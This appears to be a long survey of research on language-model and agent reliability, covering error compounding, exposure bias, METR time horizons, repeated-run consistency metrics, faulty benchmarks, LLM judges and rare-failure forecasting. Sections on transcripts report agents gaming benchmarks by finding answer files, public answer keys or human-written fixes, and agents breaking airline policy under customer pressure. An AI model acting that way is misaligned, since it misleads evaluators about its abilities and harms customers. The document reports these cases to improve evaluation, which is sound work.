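*Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes much better blindfold play less than a year later. The developers gave their system, Fugu, an opening as a list of moves and then only the opponent's latest move each turn, with no board or list of legal moves. Fugu played accurately through whole games against three leading models and an expert-strength version of Stockfish. The developers selected these four games as illustrations, so the games show that Fugu can play this well, but not how often it does.

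*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of models available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each pair played 40 games. At every turn, the models received the current position and all earlier moves but no list of legal moves, and a model lost if it failed to give a valid move in four attempts. Invalid attempts, which include formatting errors, were concentrated late in the games, and the weaker models made many more illegal moves as play went on. Losing track of earlier moves cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt always included the current position. Late positions are also less likely to resemble games in the training data, and weaker models more often reached bad positions.

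These chess tests measure legal play or memory of a position. They don't check whether a model responds consistently to two histories that lead to the same position, so they cannot replace the compression test. That test is harder to apply to a model that writes out its reasoning, because an auditor would have to average over many possible chains of reasoning to find the probability of a continuation. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the models directly whether a further clue was possible.

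Other researchers use language models to simulate a world for an agent to act in. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of SciWorld, a text environment, with 73% accuracy after three examples. Smaller models trained on recorded transitions reached 98%, though both scores measure only single-step predictions.

*World Agent* (2026) tests a longer task, in which models have to turn the events of a continuous story into changes in an explicit world state while keeping causes, timing and simultaneous events consistent. Scores for the eight models fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking causal relations.

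## Long calculations and long answers by language models

In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that autoregressive language models are doomed on long outputs because the probability of a fully correct answer falls exponentially with its length. If each token is wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from a mistake.

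Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the formula the other way round. If p is the accuracy of a single step, the number of steps that a model completes without error half the time is

ln 0.5 / ln p.

This gives 69 steps for an accuracy of 99% and 693 for 99.9%. A short test would hardly distinguish the two models, but one can complete tasks ten times as long as the other. Doubling the length requires halving the error rate, so step accuracy must rise from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. Progress that seems to slow on short tests can therefore accompany exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can finish.

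### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task in which the model only has to carry out given steps, without planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

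Suppose "apple" stands for 14, "river" for −30 and "stone" for 55. The correct running totals are 14, −16 and 39. A model that writes 14, −15 and 40 has made one mistake, in the second turn. The third turn counts as correct because adding 55 to −15 gives 40, so the model's step accuracy is two in three. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. This run counts as a failure from the second turn on, even if the model later corrects the total.

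The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

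Step accuracy fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. This may be because long inputs are harder to process whatever they contain, or because a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To test these explanations separately, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

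Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Because the researchers set the history themselves, this further drop cannot be due to some runs being harder than others. Increasing model size reduced only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

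Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make more errors after earlier errors because they are trained to produce the most likely continuation. In a conversation full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, which is a form of exposure bias that a user could notice.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The training may have shifted the models from continuing a pattern towards getting the answer right. The effect may also have disappeared because the models have no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning they write in a new turn does not refer back to their old answers. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also reduced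 self-conditioning in models that do not reason, which supports the second explanation.

Reasoning also let models process many more words in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. In 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. These figures are now out of date, and addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups.

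### Time horizons

For newer models, the best-known measure of task length is human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Only the finished work counts, so an agent can make mistakes and fix them along the way.

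Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the newest models could already do most of the tasks. METR also found that the results had become more sensitive to how it analysed the data. Correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

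METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

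The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

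The measurements also test LeCun's formula. If an agent had a constant chance of a fatal error per minute of human work, the task length it completed 80% of the time would be 32% of the length it completed half the time. For GPT-5 this would be 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts. On long tasks it appears to fail less often than predicted. At ten times its 50% horizon, a constant rate gives a success rate of 0.1%, whereas a logistic curve through METR's two estimates gives about 13%. The long-task result is less certain because it depends on METR's choice of curve.

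This pattern would arise if some tasks were hard for a model though people do them quickly, and others were easy for it though they take people a long time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found direct evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

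### Measuring exposure bias

One way to measure exposure bias in ordinary text, where many continuations are acceptable, is to compare a model with a reference model, first on true prefixes and then on prefixes the model generated. Neither the running sum nor a time horizon measures exposure bias in such text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", using models that answer questions about images.

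They set aside 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. At each token, they calculated the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, and added these up along the answer. They did this once with the true answer as the prefix and once with the student's own answer. The gap between the two totals widened as the answers got longer.

A widening gap does not establish that errors compound, because both totals grow with every token. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated the excess as a percentage:

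excess error = (total on the student's prefixes − total on the teacher's prefixes) / total on the teacher's prefixes.

The baseline uses prefixes sampled from the teacher instead of true answers, so by the chain rule it equals the joint KL between teacher and student. With ordinary distillation, the excess over this baseline rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%. The excess would have kept rising if the student's divergence from the teacher had got steadily worse as the student moved away from familiar prefixes, as in the worst case behind the quadratic bound for imitation learning.

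To reduce the excess, Chen and colleagues sampled a few of the student's own tokens at each position in the true answer, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the token after that. This kept the excess between −10% and 10%. Average scores on six benchmarks rose only from 65.0 to 66.4, perhaps because most of the benchmark questions have short answers, where the student's own prefixes matter little. Training the student on whole answers it had generated, much as DAgger does for driving, gave an average of 62.7 and took almost twice as long. Chen and colleagues suspect that the student's wrong answers were poor training material.

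An excess of zero means only that the student is no worse on its own prefixes, so it could still perform badly. The teacher is also an imperfect reference because it may predict poorly after a strange prefix.

The levelling off agrees with an older result. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and let it continue either real text or text it had written itself. Automatic scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1% at most. To measure the error in next-word probabilities, they needed known true probabilities, so they treated one trained model as the source of the data and trained a smaller one on its output. The smaller model's error was about 1% to 2% larger after its own prefixes. Neither gap grew much as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 100 tokens. The 2% and the 30% are not directly comparable,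 because He and colleagues used bounded distances at single positions instead of accumulated KL.

He and colleagues then damaged the prefixes on purpose. Shuffling the words of a real prefix almost doubled the error in the next-word probabilities, but the effect faded as the model wrote more words. They call this self-recovery.

The model recovered mostly fluency. In one sample, it continued its own text about a real air force officer by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City". The automatic scores compare word patterns with those in other articles and do not measure whether such a place exists. He et al. also point out that a model that ignores its prefix completely would pass their test, and that exposure bias may be more serious in other kinds of text.

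### False claims in long answers

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined factual accuracy rather than fluency. He split language models' long factual answers into separate claims and checked whether evidence supported each one. He then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to its end. The table gives his results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

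| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative increase | Unsupported at end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

Larger models are more reliable in absolute terms, both at the start and at the end of an answer, although Chakrabarti concludes that they are less reliable. The relative increase is larger for them mainly because they start from a lower rate. A rise of 17 percentage points more than doubles a rate of 11%, but would increase a rate of 63% by about a quarter.

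The relative measure also has a ceiling for weak models. Chakrabarti's headline result is that the decline within an answer grows up to 39-fold with model size. This figure comes from FActScore, another question set, where the rate of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 230% for Qwen3-32B, relative to the start of the answer. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported at the start, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%.

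Measuring in odds, which have no such ceiling, removes only part of the effect. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim is unsupported grow by a factor of 1.5 over the course of an answer from the smallest model, and by 3.1 for the largest. One exception to the trend is on FActScore, where the larger of two OLMo models had the smaller relative increase, though with a wide margin of error.

Accuracy may decline within an answer simply because the best-known facts come first and the obscure ones later. To test whether one false claim leads to another, Chakrabarti took answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims and compared the claims that followed each kind. For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For Qwen3-8B, the factor was 1.71. Unsupported claims therefore cluster more in the larger model's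 answers, although it makes fewer of them. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% of the time for Qwen3-8B.

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were generating text. A stronger model scored each possible next token, and where the two models' predictions differed greatly, he reduced the probability of tokens with unusually large differences while keeping the average difference the same. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, across six models from three families. But the stronger model's scores also contain information about which tokens are likely to be false, so the improvement may come from that information rather than from breaking a chain of errors. The altered histories in the running-sum experiment are better evidence that errors cause further errors.

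This single-author study covers only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it does not establish how the much stronger models of late 2026 behave. It still gives evaluators a reason to report accuracy by position in the answer, in both absolute and relative terms. Monitoring a model's uncertainty may not be enough to catch unsupported claims. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series.

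### Decisive tokens and repairs

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun's formula treats all tokens alike. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. Grammar and the nearby words largely determine the rest, and these tokens become easier to predict as the context grows. Their own formula has two error rates:

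P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Here k is the number of decisive tokens, e₁ is their error rate, and e₂ is the much lower error rate of the others.

If decisive tokens are a fixed share of the text, the chance that the whole answer is right still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly than if every token were decisive. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 90 decisive ones, and the model gets each of these wrong 1% of the time and never errs on the rest. The answer is then right about 40% of the time. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the result depends on how the number of decisive tokens grows with length.

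| Growth of k with length | Decisive tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| No further growth | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than length, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. The 9% figure is a share of tokens, so it cannot confirm this. They acknowledge nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

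They also cite majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that uniform errors would rule out such a gain, but this does not follow. If 40% of the attempts are right and the wrong answers are all different, the right answer is still the most common.

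The assumption that errors are permanent may be the weaker part of LeCun's argument. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing this assumption with a simple alternative, in which a model that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. If the model has a 1% chance of leaving the track at each step and a 5% chance of returning, the probability that it is on track after 100 steps is 83%, and this hardly changes afterwards. Without returns, the probability would be 37% and would keep falling. A program that checks each step, such as a proof checker, can make returns possible by letting the model go back and try again. Miranda proposes testing which of the two assumptions fits real systems better but gives no results.

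An exponential limit reappears in Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper from July 2026. An output counts as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within a chosen tolerance. Suppose that at every step, as long as the output is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself. Then the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most

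γ × e^(−εL),

where γ is at most 1 and gets smaller as earlier, tolerable errors add up. For ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the limit is 37%, as in LeCun's formula.

Majumdar's result does not require errors to be independent, because ε is a minimum that applies whatever came before. But it does assume that later tokens cannot undo an error, since the distance measure must never decrease as the two texts get longer. Under such a measure, an answer that reads "17 × 6 is 112; no, it is 102" would remain wrong, though most users would accept it. Majumdar suggests counting failed tests as the distance for code, but this count can violate the assumption, because it can fall when a later line replaces a faulty function.

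Majumdar includes a verifier that detects and corrects deviations, but in the formula it can only increase γ, so the exponential factor remains. A verifier that makes the model rewrite a fatal error would break the assumption behind that factor. The other condition, a minimum error rate at every step, conflicts with the claim by Arbuzov and colleagues that most tokens become almost certain. If the error rate is close to zero at most steps, the smallest rate is too, and the limit is not very informative.

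High success rates on long tasks are hard to explain if every wrong token makes the task fail. An agent that completes half of its 100,000-token tasks would then have to average about one error per 144,000 tokens. More plausibly, many errors are harmless or the agent repairs them, but the success rate alone is not enough to confirm this.

The exponential formula fits better when the user needs every statement to be right and the model does not retract its mistakes. About 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims on LongFact++ were unsupported even at the start of an answer. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 10% of answers with 20 claims would have every claim supported. Errors become more common towards the end of an answer, which would lower this figure, while clustering of errors would raise it.

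## Repeated runs of AI agents

An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser or a booking system. A 50% time horizon does not show whether an agent that has completed a task once would complete it again. An agent that succeeds half the time may always complete the same half of its tasks, or it may have an even chance on each one. If it always fails on the same tasks, users can learn not to give it those tasks, but they cannot plan around random failures.

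*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a policy document and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

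Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, different data formats or simulated tool failures. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcript for broken rules. The researchers calculated twelve scores from these runs, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

### Comparing whole runs

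Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of a task's runs that succeed. Each task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, one with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The formula flatters erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because chance alone often tips the results one way.

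Two runs can also reach the same result through different sequences of actions. To compare them, the researchers count how often each type of action occurs and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. This is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds 1. To compare the order of actions, they take the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and divide it by the length of the longer sequence. They subtract each measure from 1 to get a similarity.

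Suppose one run looks up a booking, reads the policy and issues a refund, while another reads the policy before looking up the booking. Both runs take each action equally often, so their similarity in action frequency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in three actions, so their similarity in order is only 1/3. This reordering is harmless, but issuing the refund before reading the policy would not be, and edit distance gives both changes the same score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out these measures where varied approaches are welcome.

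### What improved

The table shows the range of each score across the 15 agents, taken from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the trends that Rabanser and colleagues report.

| Measure | Range | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 | Little improvement |
| Similar action frequencies | 0.77–0.90 | Little improvement |
| Similar order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | Little improvement |
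| Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 | Little improvement |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81–1.00 | Near the ceiling |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82–1.00 | Near the ceiling |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | Modest improvement |
| Calibration of confidence | 0.36–0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination between successes and failures | 0.54–0.75 | Better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
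| Brier score (combines the previous two) | 0.43–0.84 | Better on τ-bench |
| Share of tasks without violations | 0.67–0.99 | Clear improvement |
| Mildness of violations | 0.39–0.88 | No trend reported |

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance level.

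The high scores for tool failures are partly due to the test's design. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, but then retried each failed call up to three times, with a chance of recovery that rose from 30% to 70% across the retries, so the agent encountered a lasting failure in only about 2% of calls.

Across the same 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid progress in accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA.

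The scoring accounts for part of this contrast. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, which left less room for improvement. Between the lowest and highest scores, the shortfall from perfect reliability shrank by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate fell by three-quarters. Reliability still improved less than accuracy, but "small" understates the change. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight-line projection would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect progress to slow because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last.

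The overall score excludes safety. The researchers calculate a separate safety score by weighting violations by severity, from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and subtracting the average weight over all tasks from 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe on 1% of tasks and behaves safely on the rest would score 0.99, and averaging that with other scores would hide the danger. The safety score can hide it too, because an agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks would also score 0.99. A deployer therefore needs to see the severe violations separately.

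Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the tracker, however, nine of the 15 agents had an average violation severity above 0.5, the value for medium severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all such measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts.

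### Success in any run or in every run

Two common measures of repeated runs have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For independent runs that each succeed with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and k = 8, pass@k is nearly 100% and pass^k is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits an airline that has to handle the same request correctly for all eight customers who make it.

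The 43% applies only if every task has a 90% chance of success. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth has the same average, but both measures are then 90% for any k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that when τ-bench was new, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on its retail tasks and in all eight runs on 25% of the tasks. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 2% of them, so many of the failures must have fallen on the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows this pattern by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

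To estimate pass^k from n runs, researchers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed and k = 3, four of the ten possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 51%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

Training can improve an agent's consistency without widening the range of tasks it can solve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Single-run success rose in all five areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But pass@5 did not change by a statistically significant amount, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems mainly to have helped with tasks the model could already solve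 occasionally.

Milletarì and Kundu also show how repeated runs can make results look more precise than they are. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate, but the correct standard error for new tasks of the same kind was 0.073. Unlimited runs of each task would have reduced the correct figure only to about 0.071, because there would still be only 20 tasks. The Princeton results for τ-bench come from 26 tasks.

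### What a transcript adds to the result

A faulty grader or task can make a final score wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of 13 agents on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and that stronger agents failed more often. Language models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every question by hand.

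Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies 1.6% on the faulty ones. Removing tasks because agents fail them would inflate any score, but the earlier audit also found errors in 24 tasks, which supports the finding that about half were faulty.

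Transcripts also reveal when an agent succeeded without solving the task. Before publishing their final results, the Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, learn the benchmark's name from file paths, and look up the answers on public websites. They blocked all three. They also found that agents had failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing.

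Some agents score well but take forbidden steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which analysed 21,730 runs, reports agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo granted the exception about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores.

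Kirgis and colleagues reject the objection that a success counts however the agent achieves it, because a benchmark is supposed to predict performance elsewhere. An agent that finds a test's answer key online has shown some skill at searching, but finding answer keys will not help a customer whose problem has none.

### Language models as judges

Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, so evaluators often use language models as judges. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges find four kinds of flaw: leaked answers, broken tools, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. It compares the verdicts of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human grades.

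The judges found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run three programs and report the labels in the resulting plot, but it read the labels in the plotting code instead. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human-written fix in the project's version history.

Accuracy varied widely with the flaw and the judge. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the transcripts that human graders considered open to guessing and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of the transcripts with tool failures and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. The F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are right, ranged from 0.14 to 0.74. These figures may be optimistic, since the human graders could see the judges' verdicts.

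False alarms become a larger problem when flaws are rare. GPT-5.4 detected 70% of leaked answers and wrongly flagged 16% of the other transcripts. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 transcripts contained a leak, it would flag 35 of them along with 152 others, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. People can discard false alarms by checking the flagged transcripts, but they will not find any of the 15 leaks the judge missed unless they also read some of the unflagged ones.

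Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels on transcripts that were not used to write its instructions. They argue that looking for one behaviour is much easier than doing the whole task, so a model can be a poor agent but a useful judge. That may be true, but the result for tool failures shows that the claim needs checking each time. Rabanser and colleagues leave human validation of their GPT-4o safety scores to future work.

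### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

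This calculation assumes that the grader notices every failure. If a judge detects only half of them, 300 clean verdicts put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts for human graders who catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 for a judge that catches 50%. For a judge with Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for tool failures, the same formula gives about 350 transcripts.

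The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the danger is a kind of task on which the agent always fails. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, and such tasks could still make up 9.5% of the tasks the agent will meet. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero after a perfect record, even though the true failure rate may not be zero.

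Finally, the test cases must resemble those the agent meets in use. A later section examines bounds for cases that change. The agent must also stay the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats evidence of reliability as expiring when developers change the model, its tools or the documents it consults.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure that has not yet occurred in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful response, instead of recording only whether it did. They use the model's token probabilities or sample many responses to the same prompt, so they can measure the risk from a prompt even if the model refuses it 999 times in 1,000.

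The researchers then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. They convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts in which they would expect one score that high. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should often lie close to a straight line, so the researchers extend that line to larger numbers of prompts.

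On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces harm with probability 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying this factor twice more gives probabilities of about 0.006 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

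Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts requesting instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

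Small risks add up across prompts, so the highest risk from any single prompt understates the total. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, for up to 500,000 prompts.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals break this assumption. The forecast is also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest, and the experiments use far fewer prompts than the billions that a widely used model receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates on 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts gave good forecasts for the other 70%, but both parts came from the same collection. These studies examined single responses and multiple-choice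 answers. For agents, sampling hundreds of long runs per task would take far more computation.

### Answer sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal calibration produces a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain an acceptable answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes the usual version for open-ended questions, which works with complete responses:

1. Take N calibration questions with known answers. Sample several responses to each, and group those with the same meaning.
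2. Give each group a score for how doubtful it is, such as the share of samples outside the group. Record the score of the correct group for each question.
3. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new question, sample and score responses in the same way, and return every group whose score does not exceed the threshold.

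With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

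Calibrating each step separately would give a much weaker guarantee for the whole output. *CoVeR* (2025) notes that the guarantee over L steps is only (1 − α)ᴸ, which shrinks as L grows, as in LeCun's formula.

Even when calibration uses whole responses, the prediction set cannot include an answer that the model never sampled. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to questions for which the correct answer is among the samples. If 85% of questions meet this condition, a nominal coverage of 90% on those questions guarantees only 76.5% coverage across all questions. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) accounts in its calibration for the possibility that no sample is acceptable.

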